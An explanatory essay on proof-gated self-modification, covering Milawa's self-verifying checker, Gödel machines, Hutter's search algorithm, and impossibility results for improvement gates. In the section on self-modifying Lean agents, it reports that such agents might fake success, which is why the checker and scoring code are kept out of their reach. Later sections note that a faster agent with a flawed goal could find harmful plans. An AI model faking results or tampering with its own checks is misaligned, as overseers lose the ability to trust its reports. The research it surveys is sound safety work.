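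Proofs about language models are still limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for a few text samples. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the simpler networks that researchers often use to interpret a language model. These stand-ins represent the model's activity as a short list of features that people can label. For one layer of GPT-2, special training cut the proved limit on how much the stand-in could differ from the model by about 90%. Yet only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when words in the text were replaced with synonyms.

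Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the texts in which one word was replaced with a synonym. A better explanation can't prove that an unstable model is stable. The verifiers also couldn't yet track a set of possible inputs through the whole model with useful precision.

Statements about all possible texts are also hard to prove because there are so many texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text, unless somebody describes the permitted inputs more compactly, for example with a grammar.

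AI systems might also write the missing specifications. In *ConVer* (2026), language models write contracts, which state what each part of an ordinary program requires and guarantees, and a verifier checks them. The best model succeeded on seven of 11 programs with loops or recursion. On a larger set of complex programs, the main limit was the quality of the contracts. More capable models will probably write better contracts, because the code and the property to prove already have a formal meaning.

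No such starting point exists for "contains a cat". An AI-written definition that covered real photos would probably be another classifier, and a proof that the two classifiers agree would not show that either is right. For "gives good advice", people would also have to settle whose goals count and how to weigh risks, and the result of the advice would depend on facts outside the program. With a complete explanation of a network, we would know which function it computes, but we would still have to judge whether that is the function we want and whether future inputs will resemble those we tested.

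Better tools are therefore most likely to help with properties that people can already state. A new version of VNN-COMP's specification language can describe several networks at once, or several runs of the same network. Developers can then ask whether raising one input ever lowers the output, or whether a new network's outputs stay within a set distance of the old one's.

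## Which systems already change themselves under proof?

A proof checker's job can be defined exactly, because it should accept only valid proofs and the rules of a logic determine which proofs are valid. A theorem prover can therefore replace its own checker after proving that the replacement is acceptable. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a prover that does this.

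Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, an established prover that takes large steps, such as simplifying a whole formula, without writing out a detailed proof. ACL2's users must trust the code behind those steps, and Davis lists reasoning errors that its developers fixed in 17 releases between 1998 and 2009. Davis wanted equally large steps, but with a guarantee that a detailed proof exists for everything they establish.

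### How Milawa replaces its checker

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa as starting with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of those lines form a simple proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in full using the logic's basic rules. The rest handle four commands, of which two define functions, one proves theorems, and one, `switch`, replaces the checker.

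Level 1 has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a proof has to spell it out:

```
1   A or B          given
2   (not A) or A    basic rule
3   B or A          cut rule, from 1 and 2
```

The cut rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "(not A) or C". Here C is A.

The Level 2 checker accepts this reordering as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. To install Level 2, the user does the following:

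1. Define the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic.
2. Use the current checker to prove a theorem about it, the fidelity claim.
3. Enter the `switch` command. If the fidelity claim is among the proved theorems, the kernel uses the new checker from then on.

The fidelity claim is roughly this:

If new(x) accepts, then there is a p such that Level1(p) accepts and p has the same conclusion as x.

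Whatever the new checker accepts was already provable. To prove this for the reordering step, Davis wrote a function that takes a Level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds the two missing lines. He then proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of "B or A". By induction, a proof with many shortcuts can be expanded one shortcut at a time. The kernel never has to run the expansion, because knowing that it would work is enough.

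The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after the switch the computer runs a Lisp program. The kernel creates both from the same definition so that a user can't prove the claim about one checker and then run another.

### From Level 1 to Level 11

Davis could not go straight from Level 1 to the finished prover because the proof would have been far too large. Even the fidelity proof for Level 2, including its groundwork, involves 4,188 theorems and takes 1.7 gigabytes. But each new level shortens the proofs needed to install the next. Level 3 adds rules about equality, Level 7 can split a problem into cases, and Level 10 can rewrite formulas using equations that hold under stated conditions. At Level 11, a single step can apply a series of Milawa's proof-finding procedures.

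Davis measured how the levels affect the proofs of two lemmas. Sizes are in millions of Lisp pairs, the units from which Milawa builds its data.

| Checker | First lemma: size | First lemma: checking time | Second lemma: size | Second lemma: checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,681 | 3.2 hours | Out of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 441 | 49 minutes | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| Level 7 | 36 | 5.5 minutes | 222 | 31 minutes |
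| Level 9 | 76 | 50 seconds | 129 | 7.3 minutes |
| Level 11 | 0.8 | 13 seconds | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

A higher level can be worse in some respects. For the first lemma, the Level 9 proof is about twice as large as the Level 7 proof. The kernel doesn't require a new checker to be better than the old one. Davis and Myreen note that installing one that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe, although Milawa could then prove nothing new.

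Davis designed the levels and planned the proofs in ACL2. With human guidance, the Level 11 prover then found Milawa's own versions of those proofs, though nobody yet had reason to trust it. Software translated each one into a form that the level below could check. The complete set contains 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes. In 2009 a full check took between 19 hours and 13 days, depending on the computer and the Lisp system. Moore points out in *Milawa* that once this check is done, the finished prover never has to write out a detailed proof again.

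### Why Gödel's theorem does not stop it

Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this result. If such a logic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it must already prove φ itself. A consistent logic does not prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". That statement amounts to saying that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's result is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is "0 = 1".

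This seems to rule out a system that replaces itself only after proving its successor sound. If the successor accepts everything the current system can prove, a proof that the successor is sound would also show that the current system is sound. Milawa avoids the problem by proving something weaker:

| Claim | What it states |
|---|---|
| Soundness | If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ is true |
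| Fidelity | If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then Level 1 accepts some proof of φ |

Soundness implies that the new checker accepts no proof of "0 = 1". Fidelity implies only that it accepts no such proof unless Level 1 also accepts one, which would hold even if Level 1 were inconsistent. To prove fidelity, Davis had to show how to turn one kind of proof into another, which doesn't require assuming that the conclusions are true.

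The reason to trust Level 1 therefore has to come from outside Milawa. Davis compares using a prover to verify itself to asking a person "Do you ever lie?" and instead relies on Level 1 being short enough for people to inspect.

The kernel also relies on this trust when it uses a new checker. Once Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, the kernel lists φ as a theorem without seeing a Level 1 proof. This is safe only if the fidelity claim is true as well as proved. In *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, Davis (2007) had planned to make this step an explicit rule that concludes φ from a proof that φ is provable. Löb's theorem allows such a rule because it applies only to statements already shown to be provable. The theorem rules out a logic that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for a statement φ it cannot prove.

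Milawa's changes to itself add no new theorems in principle, because anything Level 11 proves also has a Level 1 proof. They still help a lot in practice, because the Level 1 proof may be too large to fit on any computer. The attempt to build a Level 1 proof of the second lemma failed on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Every fidelity claim refers back to Level 1, so the standard can't drift or rise over a series of switches. A checker that used a new axiom to prove statements that Level 1 can't prove would not satisfy the fidelity claim, however plausible the axiom.

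### A proof down to the machine code

Davis and Myreen later justified trust in Level 1 with a proof in HOL4, a proof assistant whose logic is stronger than Milawa's. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they built to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly. Jitawa, which contains about 8,200 verified machine instructions, compiles new functions as it runs, so the result covers checkers that Milawa installs after starting.

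Together, these results imply that Milawa running on Jitawa proves only true statements, however the user applies `switch`. In a shorter paper with the same title, Myreen and Davis report finding mistakes in the kernel, but none that made it unsound. Installing all the levels on Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as on a leading ordinary Lisp system.

This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the proof comes from a stronger logic. Users still have to trust HOL4, the description of the processor, and a small unverified program that starts Jitawa.

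### Swapping functions in Lean

Lean can also replace code after a proof, but it requires the old and new functions to be equal. Its library defines the length of a list in the simplest way:

```
length(empty list)    = 0
length(x then rest)   = length(rest) + 1
```

This is easy to reason about, but each call has to wait for the next one to finish, so a very long list can exhaust the stack. Another version avoids this by keeping a running count, n:

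```
count(empty list, n)    = n
count(x then rest, n)   = count(rest, n + 1)
```

By induction, count(L, n) = length(L) + n for every list L and every n. The step works because count(rest, n + 1) = length(rest) + n + 1. Setting n to 0 gives the same answer as the original.

In Lean, someone can prove that a simple function equals a faster one and mark the theorem with the attribute `@[csimp]`. The compiler then uses the faster version wherever a program calls the simple one, while proofs can keep using the simple definition. The swap affects only compiled programs, so the kernel that checks proofs stays the same.

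Ye and colleagues suggest that agents could speed up Lean itself. They propose using `@[csimp]` to install faster versions of core library functions, so that every program that calls those functions could benefit without a new proof. They present this, and proved improvements to Lean's compiler, as future research.

### When an optimizer works on itself

A compiler sped up in this way would produce the same programs as before, but faster. GCC's standard build procedure uses this fact as a test. An existing compiler compiles GCC's source code to produce the stage 1 compiler. Stage 1 compiles the same source to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles it again to produce stage 3. Stages 2 and 3 must be identical.

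To see why, let G(s) be the machine code that GCC should produce from source code s, and let c be GCC's own source code. Stages 1 and 2 contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them, but if everything works, both compute G. Therefore

stage 2 = stage 1's output for c = G(c),
stage 3 = stage 2's output for c = G(c).

Stage 2 may run faster than stage 1 if GCC optimizes better than the compiler that built stage 1. Further rounds add no speed, because a faster compiler with the same behaviour produces the same code.

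An optimizer with a time limit is an exception. If a superoptimizer searches for one hour, a faster version can try more candidates in that hour and may find better code. The two versions can give different outputs, so we can't prove them equal. We can still prove that both return only code equivalent to their input, which is a form of refinement.

Matching stages don't prove that the compiler is correct. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door into every new copy of itself. Such a compiler could pass GCC's test, because stages 2 and 3 would both contain the back door.

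CakeML is a functional programming language whose verified compiler has compiled itself inside a theorem prover, HOL4. Kumar (2016) describes the compiler and a verified theorem-prover kernel that can run on the same system. A proof in HOL4 shows that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program. CakeML's developers then run the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, where every step is a logical inference. This gives a theorem compile(c) = M, where c is the compiler's source and M is machine code. By the correctness theorem, M behaves like c, so M is also a correct compiler. Producing M requires no unverified compiler, whereas CompCert's users have to trust an OCaml compiler.

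Partial evaluators can gain more from self-application before they reach the same limit. Let mix(p, s) be program p specialized to the known input s, so that running the result on the remaining input d gives p(s, d). Suppose p is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs by reading them step by step. The following results are known as the Futamura projections, after Yoshihiko Futamura, who published the idea in 1971:

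| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| mix(interpreter, program) | A compiled version of the program |
| mix(mix, interpreter) | A compiler for the interpreter's language |
| mix(mix, mix) | A program that turns interpreters into compilers |

Compiling many programs with mix means calling it repeatedly with the same interpreter. Specializing mix to that interpreter does the shared work once and produces a compiler. Specializing mix to itself saves work in the same way for someone who makes many compilers.

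Call the last program in the table g. By the definition of mix, g(p) = mix(mix, p) for every program p. If p is mix, this gives

g(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = g.

Applying g to mix therefore only produces g again.

### Checking answers instead of changes

A system may change itself without a proof about the change if a program can check each answer the system gives. For example, a SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. If such an assignment exists, the solver returns it, and it is easy to check. If none exists, many solvers output a checkable proof of that.

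In 2025 Nvidia researchers used this approach in SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents rewrite entire SAT solvers. The agents started from solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and produced versions that outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. Nobody had to prove the new solvers correct, because a wrong answer would fail its check.

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own prompts, tools and procedures for finding Lean proofs. The first agent made a single attempt at each proof. A rewritten agent only had to run without errors to enter the next round, and its score then depended on how many theorems it proved. As the agents improved, harder problems replaced those that every agent had solved.

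After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems that were not used in the process, up from 12.7% for the first agent. In a comparison run with a fixed set of practice problems, the best agent reached 32.0%. Some later agents solved fewer of the 244 problems than earlier ones. The 45.1% is well below the 99.2% that Li and colleagues cite for Goedel-Architect, whose procedure people designed.

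Unlike a switch in Milawa, these changes alter which theorems the system finds, and a new version may fail on problems that an old one solved. Checking the answers prevents false theorems but not such failures. It also takes work for every answer, whereas Milawa's users do the work of the fidelity proofs only once.

An agent that rewrites its own code might also learn to fake success, so Li and colleagues keep the Lean checker and the scoring code where the agents cannot change them. The scoring code ignores an agent's report and checks every proof again against the original theorem. It rejects `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof, and any extra commands that could substitute a different theorem. If the agents could also speed up the checker, checking answers would no longer be enough, and that change would need a proof like Milawa's.

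## What would a general proof gate on self-modification accept?

Milawa can replace only its proof checker, whereas a general proof gate would cover every part of a system, including the part that searches for improvements. Researchers have worked out two designs for such a gate. One accepts a program only if it provably computes the same function as the old one within a proved time limit. The other accepts any change that provably makes the system more successful by the system's own measure.

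### Searching through every proof

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm, M, that follows the first design. M starts with a reference program, which may be very slow, and searches for faster programs that provably do the same thing.

Let p be any program that is provably equivalent to the reference and provably takes at most t(x) steps on input x. M then finds the answer for x in at most

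5 · t(x) + d · time_t(x) + c

steps. Here time_t(x) is the number of steps it takes to compute the limit t(x) itself, and d and c depend on p but not on x. If the limit is easy to compute, M takes at most about five times p's limit on large enough inputs. This holds for every such p, even one that nobody has thought of yet. For example, the usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. If there is a method that provably takes about n² log n steps, M already achieves that rate of growth.

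M runs three processes side by side:

| Process | Share of time | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, and lists each program that a proof shows to be equivalent to the reference, with its time limit |
| B | 10% | Computes the listed limits for the current input and records the program with the lowest one |
| C | 80% | Runs the recorded program for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes |

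The factor of 5 comes from process C. Suppose the best program needs 1,024 steps and just fails to finish in the run with that limit. It finishes in the next run, which has a limit of 2,048 steps. All the runs together total at most 4,095 steps, and C gets only 80% of the time, so M needs at most about 5,119 steps.

The constant c makes M useless in practice. Process A has to go through all the shorter proofs before it reaches the one about p, so c contains the factor 2^(L+1), where L is the length of that proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the factor is roughly 2 × 10³⁰¹. Davis's proof for Milawa's second checker is more than ten million times as long as that 1,000-bit proof.

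Hutter notes that process A doesn't depend on the input, so a system that runs M repeatedly has to do most of this computation only once. A better theorem prover, such as the AI agents of Ye and colleagues, could also replace the blind search.

Another limit would remain even with better provers. Hutter writes, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all." M needs a reference program or a formal specification, so it can't be applied to a task specified only as "contains a cat".

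M also can't pass its own gate. It runs whatever the proof system shows to be equivalent to the reference, so it is correct only if the system never proves a false equivalence. A proof within the system that M is correct would therefore also prove the system consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. People can still prove M correct by reasoning outside the system, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa.

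### Proving that a change is worth making

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a gate that doesn't require the new program to behave like the old one. A Gödel machine divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs about changes to its own software. It can change any part of that software, including the proof searcher, once it has proved this inequality:

expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing as before.

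Utility is a number that the machine tries to maximize, such as the total reward it will receive in the rest of its lifetime. Continuing as before includes continuing to search, so its utility includes the gains from better changes the machine might find later. Suppose 100 days remain, and an available change would add 10 points a day but delete the proof searcher. If kept, the searcher would find a change worth 15 points a day after 20 days. Switching now gains 100 × 10 = 1,000 points, but waiting gains 80 × 15 = 1,200, so the gate rejects the first change. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted change globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and its initial method of search.

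The proofs need axioms about much more than the two programs:

| Subject | Gödel machine | Equivalence proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's state, and what it costs | A semantics for the language, usually without costs |
| Software | The machine's initial program and state | The old and new programs |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's actions, at least as probabilities | Nothing, because the proof covers every input |
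| Goal | Rewards, costs and a utility function | Equality with the old program |

The environment is usually the hardest to describe. To prove that a retrained classifier is worth installing, the machine would need axioms that relate past photos to future ones. It can use test results in its proofs, because one of its instructions turns an observation of its own memory into a theorem. But it still needs an assumption about how well those results predict performance on future photos.

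Developers regularly use measurements to improve neural networks, without proving anything about the new parameters. Schmidhuber underestimates this ability in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, where he plays down the restriction to provable changes by arguing that if no proof shows that a change is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, therefore replace the proof with a statistical test that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

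The same paper lists advantages of the Gödel machine over Hutter's algorithm, M. Process A in M always searches the same way, so M can never reduce its enormous constants, whereas a Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a faster one. M also considers only programs that are right on every input. A Gödel machine could accept a program that is wrong on inputs it will probably never receive, if its axioms about the environment justify the risk.

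Schmidhuber suggests that some speedups should be easy to prove worthwhile. If a small change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the machine may be able to prove that making the change has higher expected utility than not making it, without calculating either value.

Even justifying a switch to a faster searcher can be hard, because the searcher is valuable only if the changes it later approves are good. The machine may therefore have to prove that everything its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem obstructs such a proof. An equivalence gate avoids this problem, as Milawa does.

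### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to turn the design into a working program. Their paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011) restates the inequality as a comparison between two things the machine could execute next. It could wait until time t and then run the program that makes the change, or it could carry on as usual. The machine could propose the kind of rewrite that compilers make, evaluate it on a copy of its own state, and drop it if no proof is ready by time t.

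Both sides of the inequality use the machine's current utility function. If the machine could instead judge a change by the utility function the change would install, it could approve a function that gives every outcome a high score.

By 2011 they had built a virtual machine for a language in which a running program can inspect and modify itself. They called it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing problem solver, because although the searcher might take half the processing time, a computer twice as fast would make up for that. They also warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would tend to turn itself into a poor program.

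They also wrote a chapter for a 2012 book on general AI. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel describe the result as a formal model that is theoretically optimal under certain assumptions.

A year later, in the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the system, called Sleight, could interrupt a program to inspect it at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer. But he was still encoding the semantics of Sleight's language in a form that programs running on Sleight could use. Until that was done, the machine had no axioms from which to prove anything about its own code, so no change could pass the proof gate. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

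Steunebrink doubted that anyone could write such a machine, start it and wait for it to become highly intelligent. AI systems might instead need regular tests and corrections while they develop, much as children do at school.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

A Gödel machine rejects some useful changes because it can't prove that they are useful. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else, and formalizes the proof in Lean.

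In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it returns 1 when given the input 0. It scores 0 if it returns anything else or never finishes. Let p be an old program that returns 0, and let V be the gate. Now consider a new program q that does the following on input 0:

```
if V(p, q) accepts:
    return 0
else:
    return 1
```

This program passes its own code to V as an input. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about self-reference, guarantees that such a program exists. The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects q, because q returns 0 and is no better than p if V accepts it, and returns 1 and is an improvement if V rejects it.

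The theorem also rules out a gate that tosses coins, always reaches a decision, and is wrong at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could go through all the possible tosses and choose the more likely decision, and that program would be a gate of the kind already ruled out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

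A gate that requires a proof avoids accepting bad changes, but Moser and colleagues show that it must also reject infinitely many improvements. To prove that a new program scores higher than an old one, we have to prove that the old one scores 0. That may require proving that the old program runs forever, and no consistent proof system can prove this for every program that does.

The theorem applies to any score that depends only on the function a program computes, provided that some function scores higher than another. A pure speedup leaves that function unchanged, so it is never an improvement under such a score, and a gate that accepted exactly the improvements would reject it. The theorem is therefore about changes in behaviour. Rice's theorem is the one that limits a gate for pure speedups.

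A similar trick against an equivalence gate does little damage. Let q return 1 if the gate accepts q and 0 if the gate rejects q. A sound gate rejects q, which then returns 0 on this input, just as p does. The gate may have rejected an equivalent program, but q has to run the gate before answering, so it is slower than p anyway.

### Restricting the programs or the running time

Some restrictions on programs let a gate decide every case. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which each program looks at a fixed choice of a number's last three binary digits and returns 1 if an odd number of the chosen digits are 1s. Testing a program on 1, 2 and 4 reveals which digits it uses, so two programs that agree on these tests agree on all numbers.

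The choice of tests matters. On 3, 5 and 6, a program that uses the last two digits and one that uses only the third digit from the right both return 0, 1 and 1, but they disagree on 1. Outside such a family, a search for a disagreement ends if the programs differ but may go on forever if they are equivalent. Lu proves that no general procedure can always supply a finite set of tests that settles the question, even for two programs that finish on every input.

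Another restriction is to run each program for at most T steps and count only the answers it gives in that time. The self-referential program of Moser and colleagues then can't answer in time, because it first has to run their gate, which needs more than T steps to reach a decision. If the number of candidates is limited, the gate can try them all and find one that raises this bounded score, if one exists.

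But a rising bounded score can hide growing losses. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows this without any self-reference. Here is their construction with six tasks, where the true score counts correct answers no matter how long they take:

| Version | Correct within T steps | Correct but slower | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
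| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one correct answer faster and another answer wrong. The gate accepts all three updates because the answers they make wrong were already too slow to count. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

An equivalence gate would reject each of these updates. It would accept a version that gives all six correct answers quickly, which would raise the bounded score from 0 to 6 and leave the true score at 6. Because equivalence is transitive, no series of accepted changes can raise or lower the true score.

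### A faster agent can act differently

That true score allows unlimited time, but an agent in the real world often has a deadline. If a late answer is useless, the bounded score is the one that matters, and a pure speedup can raise it.

The same speedup can also change what the agent does. Consider a game-playing program that has one minute per move and looks as far ahead as it can. With six possible moves in each position, looking d moves ahead means examining about 6ᵈ positions. If the program becomes twice as fast, it can examine twice as many, which extends its search by

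log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39

levels on average. A full extra level takes six times the speed, and a program a thousand times as fast gains only about 3.9 levels.

Searching one level deeper can change which move a chess program chooses. A program that searches one move ahead may choose to capture a pawn with its queen. If it searches two moves ahead, it may find that the opponent can then capture the queen, and choose a different move. This can happen even if we have proved that every function in the faster program, such as the one that lists the legal moves, returns the same results as before.

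The proofs are correct, but they don't account for running time. Replacing part of a program with an equivalent part preserves the behaviour of the whole only if the rest of the program can't detect the difference, and a program that reads a clock can detect a difference in speed. The superoptimizer with a one-hour limit produced different output for the same reason.

The designer can keep the agent's behaviour the same by limiting the search to a fixed number of positions instead of a fixed time. The faster program then makes the same moves sooner, and the only gain is the time saved. Using that time to search deeper would change the agent's behaviour. We could still prove that the program makes only legal moves at any depth, but we would have to measure whether it plays better.

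Deeper search isn't always desirable outside games. If an agent's goal leaves out something people care about, speeding up the agent may let it find a harmful plan that it didn't have time to find before. A proof that each function still computes the same thing doesn't rule this out.

Training involves the same choice. Faster, exactly equivalent code produces the same network sooner if developers fix the number of training steps, but it produces a different network if they fix the number of days, because it completes more steps in that time.

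### Do speedups run out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares a self-optimizing compiler, which becomes faster only once, to someone who buys a single bond and doesn't reinvest the interest. If someone instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the investment grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years.

An optimizer that searches can use the speed it gains to try more candidates. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that is good at improving other processes should either level off or improve explosively when applied to itself, and progress at anything like a human pace would be extremely unlikely.

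A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose each round of search doubles the optimizer's speed, and the first round takes one day.

| Search steps needed for the next doubling | Length of successive rounds, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 1, ½, ¼, … | Endless doublings within two days |
| Twice as many | 1, 1, 1, … | One doubling per day |
| Three times as many | 1, 1.5, 2.25, … | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
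| No further doubling exists | 1 | Progress stops |

Steady doubling requires an exact balance, which supports Yudkowsky's view that it is unlikely. But the third kind of result occurs whenever the work more than doubles each time. The optimizer would then keep improving, more and more slowly, for as long as it could find speedups.

For many functions, equivalence-preserving speedups eventually run out. Merge sort needs at most 17 comparisons to sort eight items. Eight different items can come in 40,320 orders, and 15 comparisons with two possible outcomes each can distinguish only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them. Any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, at most one fewer than merge sort.

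The largest gains come from reference programs that waste a lot of work, and each such gain is available only once. For example, after an agent replaces the exponential search for the longest increasing subsequence with a table, no later rewrite can gain from removing that search.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. For some of these functions, every program has an equivalent program that takes at most the square root of its running time on all but finitely many inputs, so 1,000,000 steps become at most 1,000. That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and Hutter notes that no algorithm can generate the whole sequence of ever faster programs.

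Even for these functions, a proof gate must reject some correct programs that are much faster. Take Hutter's algorithm M for such a function, and let q be a correct program that needs at most the square root of M's time. Suppose the proof system could prove q equivalent to the reference. Hutter's bound, with q's own running time as the limit t, would then imply that M takes at most a constant multiple of q's time plus another constant. But M takes at least the square of q's time, which exceeds that bound once the running times are large enough. So the system can't prove q equivalent, and the gate must reject it.

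Measured gains from speeding up large programs without changing what they compute are much smaller than these theoretical ones. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Ye and colleagues sped up whole applications by 12%. Neither result shows how much of AI's overall progress in efficiency comes from such changes. A common measure of that progress is the cost of reaching a given test score, which falls both when the same network runs on faster code and when a smaller, better-trained network replaces it. Only the switch to faster code could pass an equivalence gate.
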